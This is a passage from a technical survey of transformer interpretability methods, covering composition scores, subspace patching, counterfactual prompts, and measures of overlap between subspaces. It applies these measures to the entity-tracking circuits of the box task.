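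Elhage and colleagues introduced the composition score to measure how well one head's output matches another's input. Let $W = W_OW_V$ be the matrix that turns what the writing head reads into what it adds to the stream. Let $R$ be the matrix through which the reading head takes its input. If the signal affects the reader's queries, as it does between Groups B and A, then $R = W_K^\top W_Q$. The score is

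$$C = \frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If the writer uses a single direction and the reader responds to a single direction, $C$ is the absolute cosine of the angle between them. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, derives a general form:

$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\,q_\ell\,\cos^2\theta_{k\ell}.$$

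Here $p_k$ is the share of the reader's squared strength in its $k$-th input direction, $q_\ell$ is the share of the writer's squared strength in its $\ell$-th output direction, and $\theta_{k\ell}$ is the angle between these directions. If the two heads are oriented at random, the expected value of $C^2$ is exactly $1/d$, or about 0.0013 in GPT-2 small, where $d$ is 768.

This form explains why the score can miss a narrow channel. Suppose two heads each have 64 equally strong directions and share exactly one. That match adds $1/64^2$, or about 0.0002, to $C^2$, which is less than a fifth of the chance level. If the experimenter scores only the writer's matching direction, the match adds $1/64$, which is twelve times the chance level.

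Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, applied this idea to GPT-2 small. They began with the circuit for sentences in which John gives something to Mary, where "inhibition" heads stop a later "mover" head from attending to the repeated name, so the mover head copies the other name. Scores for whole heads were mostly noise, and pairs known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. Merullo and colleagues then used singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into 64 components, each writing along a single direction. In one inhibition head, one component's match with the mover head scored five standard deviations above the average. They also found a two-dimensional channel through which an earlier head signals to the inhibition heads that a name has occurred before.

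To test whether the model uses the inhibition channel, Merullo and colleagues measured how much more attention the mover head gives to the correct name than to the repeated one. Removing the best-matching component from one inhibition head generally lowered this difference by 7 to 14 per cent. The effect is modest because several inhibition heads do the same job. They also replaced a head's whole output with a point on its one-dimensional channel. Moving the point in one direction shifted the mover head's attention away from whichever name came first, and moving it in the other direction shifted attention away from the second. The channel therefore carried a name's position rather than the name itself, much like the positional information in the box task.

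The composition score depends only on the weights and is the same for every prompt. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, instead looked for the directions that matter on a particular prompt. They decomposed the match between a query and a key, leaving aside bias terms, as

$$\mathbf{q}_t\cdot\mathbf{k}_s = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(\mathbf{u}_k\cdot\mathbf{r}_t)\,(\mathbf{v}_k\cdot\mathbf{r}_s),$$

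where $\mathbf{u}_k$ and $\mathbf{v}_k$ are the singular vectors of the head's combined query and key matrix, and $\sigma_k$ gives their strength. In GPT-2 small the sum has 64 terms. After discarding the largest set of terms that together add nothing to the score, they usually had 20 or fewer left, and often two or three. Which terms remained depended on the prompt.

*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) turns this into a search for attention-causal communication. When a head attends from one token to another, Franco and Crovella look for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace that account for the attention. If those components had not written to that subspace, the head would not have attended to that token.

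Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) refine the search in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They split the vector at a token into the outputs of all earlier components, then split each output along the head's singular directions. Each candidate signal is therefore one component's output along one direction. They rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight and remove them in order until the weight falls below a threshold, then repeat the procedure for the heads that wrote the removed signals. The resulting circuits are typically two to ten times smaller than the earlier version's, and most signals use a single direction.

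These results support the assumption behind subspace patching, with some qualifications. A signal between two heads may need only one direction, but the box circuits have dozens of heads in Groups A and B, so the subspace carrying all their signals can be much larger. Also, not every channel is narrow. Merullo and colleagues found no low-dimensional channel between the heads that record the previous token and the "induction" heads that use this record in their keys to continue a repeated text. Wang compared whole heads in the same model and found that one previous-token head had the strongest match with every induction head, so the connection evidently exists but may be spread over many directions.

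Franco and colleagues' results are also a reason to compare signals as well as heads. When they used their method to trace the two-name task in four languages, the circuits shared many components, but the signals between those components often differed by language.

### Mapping a whole model

Wang computes the composition score for every possible pair of writer and reader in seven models, including individual MLP neurons. Averaged over queries, keys and values, 70 to 89 per cent of head pairs, depending on the model, score more than two standard deviations from chance, compared with only 2 to 3 per cent in untrained models. Some of these pairs overlap in the directions they write and read more than chance would predict, and others less. Among the most strongly linked heads of GPT-2 small, which has twelve layers, the median distance from writer to reader is five layers. A signal therefore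 often stays in the stream for several layers before a head reads it, and it can be patched in those layers.

Wang also used the scores to select two directions of the residual stream and deleted them at every layer. In six models, this removed 82 to 96 per cent of the ability to copy a repeated sequence, while deleting two random directions had almost no effect. However, the deletion also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. The damage went far beyond copying in the three Pythia models, where the loss rose by more than 8 nats, which means the probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of about 3,000 or more. The evidence for a subspace specific to copying is better in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 large, where the loss rose by 1.6 and 1.3 nats.

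Wang points out that the map shows potential connections, not what passes through them on a particular input. Two heads may match well but never exchange information on the box task. The map could help an experimenter choose candidate sites, but an intervention is still needed to find out what a signal means on a given prompt.

### What the counterfactual picks out

A patch can only transfer information that differs between the two runs, however important the subspace is. For example, the counterfactual that Tang and colleagues used to find their circuits exchanges all the objects but keeps their order. The answer therefore has the same position in both prompts, and patching a subspace that held only this position would change nothing.

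To locate the positional information, they designed a different counterfactual. Each prompt has two PUT sentences, one of them for the queried box. The counterfactual reorders the phrases within the description, reorders the PUT sentences, and replaces every object with a new one. The second PUT sentence is necessary because a single one would be in the same position in the original and the counterfactual.

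In the earlier example prompt, the peach is in the second phrase and the candle in the fifth. Suppose that the counterfactual moves the phrase about Box 1 to fifth place and puts a mug in the box. For the described object, a patch at "the" then has three informative outcomes:

| Answer after the patch | What the patch transferred |
|---|---|
| peach | Nothing that affects the answer |
| candle | The position "fifth" |
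| mug | The object's name |

The counterfactual needs new objects. If it had kept the peach in Box 1, transferring the name would also give "peach", and the experimenter could not tell this apart from a patch that did nothing. To find the directions that carry the position, the experimenter trains the mask with "candle" as the target word.

### Pointers and payloads

In their study of beliefs, Prakash and colleagues used the same logic to follow information through Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In the earlier example, one person pours beer and then another pours coffee. Neither can see what the other does, and the model has to say what one of them believes a container holds.

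Prakash and colleagues explain the model's behaviour with a mechanism they call a lookback. The model puts two copies of a reference, such as "first" or "second", at different tokens. One copy, the address, is at an earlier token, along with some information, the payload. The other, the pointer, is at a later token. An attention head computes its query from the pointer and its key from the address. If the query and key match, the head attends to the earlier token and copies the payload to the later one.

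The model answers the question in two lookbacks. In the first, it uses the positions of the person and the container to find the position of the drink, and in the second, it uses the drink's position to find the word. The drink's position, "second", is therefore the payload of the first lookback and the pointer of the second. The table shows how Prakash and colleagues located each part. All the tests start from a story whose answer is "coffee".

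| Tokens patched | Counterfactual story | Predicted answer | Layers with the effect | What the patch transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and containers, with the drinks frozen | Their order reversed, new drinks | beer | 20 to 34 | Positions of the people and containers |
| Both drinks | The two sentences in reverse order, same words | beer | 33 to 38 | Address and payload of the first lookback |
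| Final colon | Order of people and containers reversed, new drinks | beer | 34 to 52 | Pointer of the second lookback |
| Final colon | The same | tea | After 56 | Payload of the second lookback |

The test on the drinks replaces the vector at "beer" with the vector at "beer" in the counterfactual, where the word comes second instead of first, and does the same for "coffee". The words stay the same, so a change in the answer must come from information at these tokens other than the words themselves.

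The last two rows show the final-token patches described earlier. The pointer "first" leads to "beer" because the patch leaves the addresses in the original story unchanged. After layer 56, the patch carried over "tea" in all 80 pairs. Prakash and colleagues conclude that the second lookback happens between layers 52 and 56.

Patching the learned subspaces at the colon gave the same pattern as patching the full vectors. As a further check, Prakash and colleagues measured how strongly each head's query matrix responds to the pointer subspace and found the strongest responses in later layers, where the lookback should take place. Full-vector patches also gave similar results in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, but they did not test subspaces in those models because it required too much computation.

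### What a sweep over layers shows

A layer sweep repeats a patch at every layer and plots the intervention accuracy. High accuracy at a layer shows that the information is present there and can still affect the answer. Accuracy can fall at later layers even if the information remains. After layer 56, for example, the pointer may still be in the residual stream at the colon, but the heads that use it have already run, so patching the pointer alone would leave the answer at "coffee".

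A sweep can also miss information partway along the information's path. In a second set of stories, Prakash and colleagues changed whether one person could see the other's actions. Patching the sentence that specifies this had an effect at layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens had an effect after layer 31. Neither patch worked between these ranges. Prakash and colleagues suspected that each patch replaced only one copy of the reference, so the pointer and address no longer matched. When they patched both places together, the effect appeared after layer 10 and remained stable through the gap.

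The opposite problem arises when one patch changes both copies. Patching the people and containers changes both the address and the pointer, so they still match and the model still finds the original drink. The effect in the first row of the table appeared only because Prakash and colleagues froze the vectors at the drinks, which kept the address at its original value. A curve can therefore be flat even when the token carries the information, because the patch left the relation between the two copies intact.

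The directions that carry a piece of information can change with depth, which also complicates a subspace sweep. An added vector stays in the stream, but later layers may add more vectors that depend on the same property, changing the overall direction. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) found a cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.90 between a concept's vectors at neighbouring layers, and the similarity faded over about ten layers. Much of the change was a transformation common to all the concepts. A single map between two layers, fitted on three quarters of the concepts, predicted the vectors of the rest better than assuming no change.

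Other measurements found faster change. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compared steering directions across layers in four models. The absolute cosine was about 0.5 between directions two layers apart and close to the level for random directions at eight layers apart, although one direction, for a risk-taking persona, stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 over 14 to 16 layers. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) covers 17 concepts in 29 models and reports that a direction turns substantially while the model is assembling a concept and settles afterwards. Noise in the estimates accounts for some of the loss of similarity in such studies, but it is unlikely to explain large changes, because two independent estimates of a direction at the same layer in *Geometric Evolution Maps* had a cosine of about 0.97.

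Some representations keep the same directions for several layers. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) trained probes to read the state of a digit puzzle at one layer and tested them at others. Probes from layers 1 to 3 failed at all later layers, while those from layers 4 to 7 worked almost perfectly on one another's layers. An experimenter therefore cannot assume that a basis fitted at one layer will suit another, but can test whether it does. To find out whether two circuits share directions, an experimenter can avoid this problem by comparing their subspaces at the same layer, because any change common to the whole stream affects both.

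Matching sweeps do not show that two tasks use the same directions. Prakash and colleagues repeated their tests at the final token on BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories about beliefs. The pointer had its effect at layers 33 to 51 and the payload after layer 59, much as before, but the pointer's subspace differed significantly between the two sets of stories. Part of this difference may come from the candidate directions, if Prakash and colleagues computed them separately for each set. Tang and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same list of candidates for both circuits.

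## Measuring overlap between two subspaces

Suppose an experimenter has found one subspace for the described object and another for the added object, both at the same token and layer. If the experimenter chose both from the same set of candidate directions, as in the box study, the simplest comparison is to count the directions they share. If the directions were learned separately for each subspace, as in DAS, the two subspaces may share no exact direction and still lie close together, so the experimenter has to measure the angles between them.

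### Counting shared directions

Let $A$ and $B$ be the sets of candidates that two masks select. Two common measures divide the number of shared candidates by different totals:

$$\text{overlap coefficient} = \frac{|A\cap B|}{\min(|A|,|B|)}, \qquad \text{Jaccard index} = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

If $A$ has 10 directions and all of them are among the 200 directions of $B$, the overlap coefficient is $10/10 = 1$ and the Jaccard index is $10/200 = 0.05$. The overlap coefficient is 1 whenever one mask contains the other, so it cannot distinguish two identical masks from a small mask inside a large one. The Jaccard index is 1 only for identical masks, but it can be low either because one mask is much larger than the other or because the masks share few directions. Two masks of 105 directions that share only 10 also have a Jaccard index of 0.05, but their overlap coefficient is about 0.1.

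If one search used a much smaller sparsity penalty $\lambda$ than the other, its mask would probably be larger and the Jaccard index lower, even if the model treated the two tasks identically. It is therefore best to report both mask sizes and the number of shared directions along with either measure. Tang and colleagues define the overlap coefficient for sets of attention heads and probably used the same formula for the subspace overlap they plot at each layer.

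### Principal angles

Principal angles are the usual way to compare subspaces with different bases. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle among the directions orthogonal to that first pair, and so on until the smaller subspace has no directions left. Let the columns of $V_1$ and $V_2$ be orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, which have dimensions $m$ and $n$. The cosines of the principal angles are the singular values $\sigma_i$ of $V_1^\top V_2$, so $\theta_i = \arccos\sigma_i$.

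Take the plane spanned by the coordinate directions $\mathbf{e}_1$ and $\mathbf{e}_2$, and the plane spanned by $\mathbf{e}_1$ and $(\mathbf{e}_2+\mathbf{e}_3)/\sqrt2$. Then

$$V_1^\top V_2 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1/\sqrt2\end{pmatrix},$$

with singular values 1 and 0.71. The planes share one direction exactly, at an angle of 0 degrees, and their other directions are 45 degrees apart.

Researchers summarise the angles in two main ways. With $r = \min(m,n)$,

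$$\text{mean cosine} = \frac1r\sum_{i=1}^r\sigma_i, \qquad \text{mean squared projection} = \frac1r\sum_{i=1}^r\sigma_i^2 = \frac{\lVert V_1^\top V_2\rVert_F^2}{r}.$$

The two planes have a mean cosine of 0.85 and a mean squared projection of 0.75. Feucht and colleagues report the mean cosine for their DAS subspaces, while *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) and *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) use the squared cosines. Values from the two measures are not comparable.

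The squared cosine corresponds more closely to what a patch does. Suppose the model writes and reads a signal along $(\mathbf{e}_2+\mathbf{e}_3)/\sqrt2$, but the experimenter patches only along $\mathbf{e}_2$. If the signal differs by 1 between the two runs, the patch moves the vector by 0.71 along $\mathbf{e}_2$. The component of that movement along the direction the model reads is $0.71 \times 0.71 \approx 0.5$, so the signal changes by 0.5, the square of the cosine between the two directions.

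Any average can hide how the overlap is distributed. Two ten-dimensional subspaces have a mean squared projection of 0.5 if they share five directions and are otherwise orthogonal, but also if all ten principal angles between them are 45 degrees. Patching one subspace fully replaces half of the other's directions in the first case and moves each of them halfway in the second. The mean cosine distinguishes the two cases (0.5 and 0.71), but the full list of angles is more informative.

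When two masks select from the same orthonormal list, every principal angle is 0 or 90 degrees, and the number of zero angles is $|A\cap B|$. The mean cosine and the mean squared projection then both equal the overlap coefficient. They also share its limitation of being 1 whenever the smaller subspace lies inside the larger one.

Dividing the sum of squares by the dimension of one subspace, rather than by the smaller of the two dimensions, measures how much of that subspace lies inside the other. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) uses this one-way measure, called containment, in a study of arithmetic. For the mask of 10 directions inside the mask of 200, the containment of the smaller mask in the larger is 1, and the containment of the larger in the smaller is 0.05.

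A similar calculation works for a single direction $\mathbf{w}$. Feucht and colleagues measure $\lVert VV^\top\mathbf{w}\rVert/\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert$, the cosine of the angle between $\mathbf{w}$ and its projection onto the subspace. They trained probes for features of a sum that repeat at fixed intervals, such as every 10 or every 100, and compared their directions with the DAS subspaces for the answers. Only the subspace for ordinary addition overlapped with the probes for the interval of 100, and addition was their only task with answers above 100. The subspaces for months, weekdays and hours could therefore share much with the addition subspace and still lack some of its content.

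### Chance levels

Two unrelated subspaces usually overlap a little, and the expected amount follows from symmetry. The squared coordinates of a random unit vector in a $d$-dimensional space add up to 1, so each is $1/d$ on average. Its expected squared projection onto a fixed subspace of $m$ dimensions is therefore $m/d$. A random $n$-dimensional subspace has $n$ basis vectors of this kind, which gives an expected sum of $mn/d$. After division by the smaller dimension,

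$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert V_1^\top V_2\rVert_F^2}{\min(m,n)}\right] = \frac{mn}{d\,\min(m,n)} = \frac{\max(m,n)}{d}.$$

Two random $k$-dimensional subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space have an expected mean squared projection of $k/d$. *Keep It CALM* (2026), a study of unsafe content in image generators, gives the same chance level for this measure. For two random 16-dimensional subspaces of Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream, it is $16/4096$, or 0.004. Their expected mean cosine is higher, at about 0.05, because squaring shrinks small numbers, so each measure needs its own baseline. Feucht and colleagues obtained their baseline from 1,000 pairs of random 16-dimensional subspaces.

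Some researchers use only the smallest principal angle. This can detect a single shared direction that an average over many angles would dilute, but the angle is 0 degrees whether two subspaces share one direction or all of them. It also tends to be smaller for larger subspaces, even random ones. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), which studies arithmetic in a space of 4,096 dimensions, therefore compares each pair with 1,000 random pairs of the same dimensions. The threshold is 10 degrees below the fifth percentile of the random pairs' smallest angles, so that a pair only slightly less orthogonal than chance does not count.

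Exceeding the chance level $k/d$ is a weak test in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compared four-dimensional subspaces for a persona across four subject areas, including medicine and code. Their average overlap was 0.513, about 657 times the chance level of $4/5120$. But the subspaces for style overlapped more, at 0.801, and those for topic overlapped slightly less, at 0.455. High overlap across subject areas is therefore not specific to personas, which the comparison with chance alone would not have shown.

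The formula for masks is similar. With $N$ candidates, each direction in $A$ is also in a random mask $B$ with probability $|B|/N$, so the expected overlap coefficient is $\max(|A|,|B|)/N$. Two random masks of 50 directions among 500 candidates share five on average, which gives an overlap coefficient of 0.1.

Real masks, however, tend to select leading components, even when the tasks are unrelated. The two runs differ little along a low-variance component for nearly every pair of prompts, so including it seldom raises the target's logit by more than the penalty. If both masks select 50 components at random from the leading 100, they share 25 directions on average and overlap by 0.5. The table compares the possible baselines for two 50-dimensional subspaces in CodeLlama-13B, whose residual stream has 5,120 dimensions.

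| Where the random directions come from | Expected overlap | An observed overlap of 0.5 is |
|---|---|---|
| The whole residual stream | 0.01 | About 51 times chance |
| All 500 candidates | 0.1 | Five times chance |
| The leading 100 candidates | 0.5 | Equal to chance |

A fair baseline should therefore favor high-variance directions as much as the real search does. One way is to sort the candidates by variance, divide them into bands, and draw random masks that take as many directions from each band as the real masks do. Training masks on unrelated tasks with the same candidates would be a more direct control, because it would also reflect any other biases in the search. An overlap can be well above chance even when the baseline is high. For random masks of 50 directions from the leading 100, the overlap averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so an observed value of 0.7 would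 be four standard deviations above chance.

The same problem affects random controls for the effect of a patch. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that patching eight leading principal components in reasoning models had a much larger effect than patching eight random directions.

DAS can also favour high-variance directions because of where its search starts. Feucht and colleagues and Juan and colleagues both start with random directions inside the span of the principal components that explain about 90 per cent of the variance. If that span had 100 dimensions, two 16-dimensional subspaces would overlap by 0.16 before any training, about 40 times the overlap expected in the whole residual stream. In Feucht and colleagues' results, the change in overlap with depth is therefore stronger evidence than the distance from a random baseline.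 The overlap between the answer subspaces of different tasks rises around layers 16 to 20, close to where the model computes the sum, and the starting point alone is unlikely to explain a rise at those layers.

### Weighting directions by the data

All the measures so far give every direction in a subspace the same weight. Suppose two masks of ten directions each share only one, and the activations have a variance of 90 along the shared direction and 1 along each of the others. The overlap coefficient is 0.1, yet the shared direction accounts for 91 per cent of the variance that each mask captures. Data-weighted similarity gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary more.

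Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use it to compare what attention heads read from the residual stream. For a head's combined matrix $W = W_OW_V$, the product $M = W^\top W$ describes which directions the head reads and how strongly. The similarity of heads $a$ and $b$ is

$$S(M_a,M_b) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(M_aM_b)}{\lVert M_a\rVert_F\,\lVert M_b\rVert_F}.$$

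This measure is 1 if both heads read the same directions in the same proportions, and 0 if they read orthogonal subspaces. To weight the measure, Bushnaq and colleagues find the principal axes of the activations and scale each axis by the spread of the data along it. They multiply $W$ by these scaled axes before computing $M$, so an axis along which the data do not vary contributes nothing.

The weighting changes the chance level too. For unweighted random matrices of rank $k$, Bushnaq and colleagues derive an expected similarity of about $k/(d+k+1)$. Their small model has $d = 768$ dimensions and heads of dimension $k = 128$, which gives 0.1427, and a simulation with 1,000 random pairs gave the same value. No such formula exists for the weighted version, so they apply the same weighting to random matrices to get a baseline. The weighted version needs its own baseline because even unrelated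 heads look similar if most of the variance lies along a few axes.

Bushnaq and colleagues made this comparison for heads that attend to the previous token. What the heads read was about as similar from head to head as it was for weighted random matrices, or slightly less similar, and what they wrote was about as similar or slightly more. They take this as weak evidence that the heads mostly carry different information, although they all attend to the same place.

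Weighting by variance can also hide directions that matter. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) trained probes to recognise which of ten languages a word belonged to. In the middle layers of every Qwen3 model it tested, and of several others, the probes were close to chance on the components that held 98 per cent of the variance but at least 99 per cent accurate on the remaining components. A variance-weighted comparison of those layers would therefore give almost no weight to the directions that identify the language. The OPT and XGLM models did not show this pattern.

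For a patching experiment, it would be better to weight directions by the spread of $\mathbf{h}_c-\mathbf{h}_o$ than by the spread of the activations, because the patch inserts this difference. A direction along which activations vary widely across ordinary text but hardly differ between the two prompts would then get little weight.

No measure based on variance shows how strongly a direction affects the output. Juan and colleagues used DAS to find 22-dimensional subspaces that control the answers to sums in Gemma4-12B-it. They compared these with the nine directions along which the output layer distinguishes the ten digits. Only about a tenth of each subspace, measured by containment, lay within those nine dimensions. When they removed that part, intervention accuracy fell from 70–87 per cent to below 1 per cent. Two subspaces could therefore overlap heavily and still differ in the small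 part that determines the next word.

### CKA and RSA

Two popular methods for comparing representations cannot show whether two tasks use the same directions. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), the experimenter computes the distance between every pair of activations in one representation, does the same for the matching activations in the other, and correlates the two lists of distances. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares inner products instead. Let $X$ and $Y$ contain the two sets of activations, with one row for each input and the average subtracted. The linear version is

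$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

Rotating a set of vectors preserves the distances and inner products between them, so both methods give a perfect score whenever $Y = XQ$ for some rotation $Q$.

Suppose the model stored the described object's position along $\mathbf{e}_1$ and the added object's position along $\mathbf{e}_2$, with the same values for "first", "second" and so on. RSA and CKA ignore rotation, so both would score 1, but the principal angle would be 90 degrees and a patch along $\mathbf{e}_1$ would leave the added object's position unchanged. Ignoring rotation makes sense when comparing separately trained models, because their axes have no common meaning. But two circuits in one model write to the same residual stream, and the heads that read it respond to fixed directions, so a rotation can determine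 whether those heads receive the signal.

Juan and colleagues compared sums written as text with the same sums shown as images. In both formats the activations formed circles, with answers that end in the same digit close together. But the planes containing the circles for addition barely overlapped between text and images, with an average overlap of 0.008 and a maximum of 0.093. Patches carried over well between the two formats only after the researchers rotated and rescaled them.

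They also applied RSA to the 13 dimensions of each subspace that have no direct effect on the next digit. The average correlation across text, images, addition and subtraction was 0.765, which suggests a common arrangement of the numbers. But random subspaces of the same size reached 0.545, so RSA, like the measures of shared directions, needs a realistic baseline.

### Different subspaces for the same information

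A low overlap does not prove that two tasks use separate channels, because the model may store the same information more than once. Suppose it writes an object's position along components 3 and 7, and patching either one raises the target's logit by 4, while patching both raises it by 4.5. With $\lambda = 1$, including the second component raises the logit by another 0.5 but increases the penalty by 1, so the best mask includes only one of them. Small differences between the training prompts could make the search select component 3 for one task and component 7 for the other. The masks would then not overlap, even though both circuits use both components.

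Repeating the search with a smaller penalty would reveal this kind of redundancy, because both masks would then include both components. Another check is to patch each task using the subspace found for the other task, which tests the causal effect directly.

DAS has a related problem because it fixes the number of directions in advance and has no penalty for including useless ones. If only four of 16 directions affect the output, training barely constrains the other 12. Two runs on the same task could then share those four directions and little else, giving an overlap of about 0.25.

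The overlap between repeated runs on one task is a useful upper reference point. Juan and colleagues trained their subspaces with several random seeds. The subspaces for addition and subtraction overlapped by 0.45, almost 80 times the chance level of $22/3840$, but less than subspaces from different seeds for the same operation. The subspaces for the two operations therefore differ by more than seed variation alone. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, the subspaces remained stable when recomputed on resampled data.

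It is unclear how closely runs with different seeds should agree. When Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed one model's weights with different seeds and matched each direction to its closest counterpart in the other run, the average cosine was only about 0.5, compared with 0.13 before training. They doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition, since many may describe its computation equally well. If so, an overlap well below 1 between two tasks may be as high as the overlap between two searches on the same task.

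## The DESCRIPTION and PUT circuits compared

Tang and colleagues compared the two circuits first by their attention heads and then by the directions they use to send positional information. The circuits share few of their early heads, but the subspaces they use at the end of the prompt look very similar.

### The heads in each circuit

The table gives the size of each group in CodeLlama-13B. Overlap here is the overlap coefficient for the heads.

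| Group | What its heads do | DESCRIPTION | PUT | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Collect information about the phrase at its box label | 10 | 21 | Small |
| C | Fetch the object's position from that label to the label in the query | 25 | 40 | Small |
| B | Bring the position from the query's label to the final "the" | 26 | 20 | Substantial |
| A | Use the position to find the object and raise its logit | 45 | 37 | Substantial, the highest of the four |

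The DESCRIPTION circuit has 106 of the model's 1,600 heads, and the PUT circuit has 118. Two random groups of 45 and 37 heads would have an expected overlap coefficient of 45/1,600, or 0.03. If both groups came from the same ten layers, it would be 0.11. The overlap in Groups A and B is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. In Group D, a single shared head gives a coefficient of 0.1, so even a small overlap there could exceed the level expected by chance.

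The search procedure may make the early groups look more different than they are. Tang and colleagues averaged each head's score over 200 prompts, ranked the heads, and kept those above the point where the curve of scores bends. A head just above this cutoff in one circuit and just below it in the other counts as unshared, although it matters about equally to both. The selected heads served as the receivers in the search for the next group. Because the two versions of Group B differ, the two searches for Group C started from different receivers, and any differences in Group C carried over to the search for Group D.

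One detail of the scoring needs checking before anyone repeats the search. Tang and colleagues write the score as

$$S = \frac{\log p_{\text{patch}} - \log p_{\text{orig}}}{\log p_{\text{orig}}}$$

and discard heads with positive scores. But log probabilities are negative, so a patch that makes the correct object less likely gets a positive score. The rule would make sense if they had inserted activations from the original run into the counterfactual run, where a useful head makes the original object more likely and scores below zero. That reading also fits their remark that they kept the heads that restore performance. It would mean, however, that the search tested whether a head's output helps to restore the answer rather than whether the answer depends on it.

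### Swapping one group at a time

Different heads can perform the same function. To test this, Tang and colleagues swapped groups between the circuits one at a time, which they call a leave-one-out analysis. For example, to test Group D on the described object, they kept Groups A, B and C of the DESCRIPTION circuit and replaced its ten Group D heads with the 21 from the PUT circuit. They then replaced the output of each head outside this combined circuit with its average and measured how often, over 100 prompts, the described object was among the model's two most likely next words. They counted the top two words because the box contains two objects and either may come first.

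Group D had the highest accuracy of the four groups after the swap, despite its small overlap in heads. Tang and colleagues conclude that the Group D heads serve a similar function in both circuits, binding objects to box labels. This is plausible because the swapped heads could apparently operate at every token, so the heads that normally read the PUT sentence could read the description instead. The two kinds of phrase also have much the same form.

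But a swap also scores well if the group hardly matters. If the model can name the object without any Group D heads, it can also do so with the wrong ones. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025), from which Tang and colleagues took the method, guards against this by also swapping in random components. It rescales each result so that 0 is the score with random components and 1 is the score of the intact circuit. Suppose the intact circuit scores 0.80 and the swapped one 0.70. If random heads score 0.10, the normalised result is 0.86, and the swapped heads work nearly as well as the originals. If random heads score 0.65, the normalised result is only 0.33. Tang and colleagues' text reports no such baseline for the swap.

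Two other studies give reasons to want one for Group D in particular. When Prakash and colleagues traced the original circuit in Llama-7B, they tested whether each group carries the object's name, the box label or the object's position. Group D responded to none of these tests, so they described it by where its heads attend, which is mostly within their own phrase. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) traces a circuit for prompts that swap the contents of two boxes. The circuit's earliest group of heads works at the box label in the initial description, much like Group D. In Gemma-2-9B, pruning removed that whole group, and the circuit of the remaining 38 heads was still correct 89 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for random sets of the same size. Oh and Demberg suggest that the residual stream may already contain the necessary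 information at the relevant tokens without those heads.

A separate experiment supports the idea that the box label in a PUT sentence holds important information. Tang and colleagues trained probes to recognise whether a given object is in a given box, and used them to delete this information from the vector at the label. In a few early layers, this made CodeLlama-13B omit the added object but still name the described one. When they deleted the information at the object's own token instead, the model often lost both objects. In about 80 per cent of these errors, it named an object next to the correct one in the prompt, so positional information still guided its answer. Tang and colleagues think Group D uses the information at the label, although they did not intervene on those heads in this experiment.

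Nikankin and colleagues found a partly similar pattern when they compared circuits for the same task posed in text and in images, such as counting words in a list and counting things in a picture. After correction for chance, the circuits shared 38 per cent of their components at the last token, 12 per cent at the question and almost none at the data (the list or the picture). As in the box task, the overlap was greatest near the answer. When they swapped parts between the circuits, the parts for the question and the answer were interchangeable, but swapping the parts that process the data sharply reduced performance. This swapping test is easier for the early heads in the box task, because both circuits process short English phrases about an object and a box.

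### The subspace experiment

Tang and colleagues compared the positional signals using prompts with seven description phrases and two PUT sentences. The table shows their example but omits five of the description phrases.

| Part of the prompt | Original | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| First description phrase | apple, Box 1 | cake, Box 3 |
| Second description phrase | jade, Box 2 | orange, Box 1 |
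| First PUT sentence | map, Box 3 | pear, Box 1 |
| Second PUT sentence | photo, Box 1 | pin, Box 3 |
| Query | Box 1 | Box 1 |
| Correct objects | apple, photo | orange, pear |

In the counterfactual run, the Group C heads attend to the two earlier mentions of Box 1, in the second description phrase and the first PUT sentence. The Group B heads move information about those positions to the final "the". The patch then copies all or part of the vector at this "the" into the original run. The Group A heads compute their queries from the patched vector and attend to the objects in the same positions in the original prompt, which are "jade" in the second description phrase and "map" in the first PUT sentence.

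Neither object is in Box 1, so the model should name them only if the patch carried over a position. A patch that transferred the objects' names would instead make "orange" and "pear" more likely.

Tang and colleagues trained one mask with "jade" as the target and another with "map", both over the same list of principal components. They then measured the effect of each mask on both objects. If the circuits sent positions along separate directions, the model would still choose "photo" as the added object under the mask trained for "jade", and "apple" as the described object under the mask trained for "map".

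Each mask changed both answers about equally well. The results were close to those for the full vector, which affected both objects in the middle layers. The two masks also overlapped heavily at around layers 15 to 25, where the model uses the positional information.

This result is less surprising because the two circuits share many Group A heads. Each shared head uses a single query matrix for both objects, so both signals must lie along directions that the matrix responds to. But a head in CodeLlama-13B has 128 query dimensions, enough for two separate signals, so the shared heads alone did not guarantee a shared subspace.

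### The same subspace or an equivalent one

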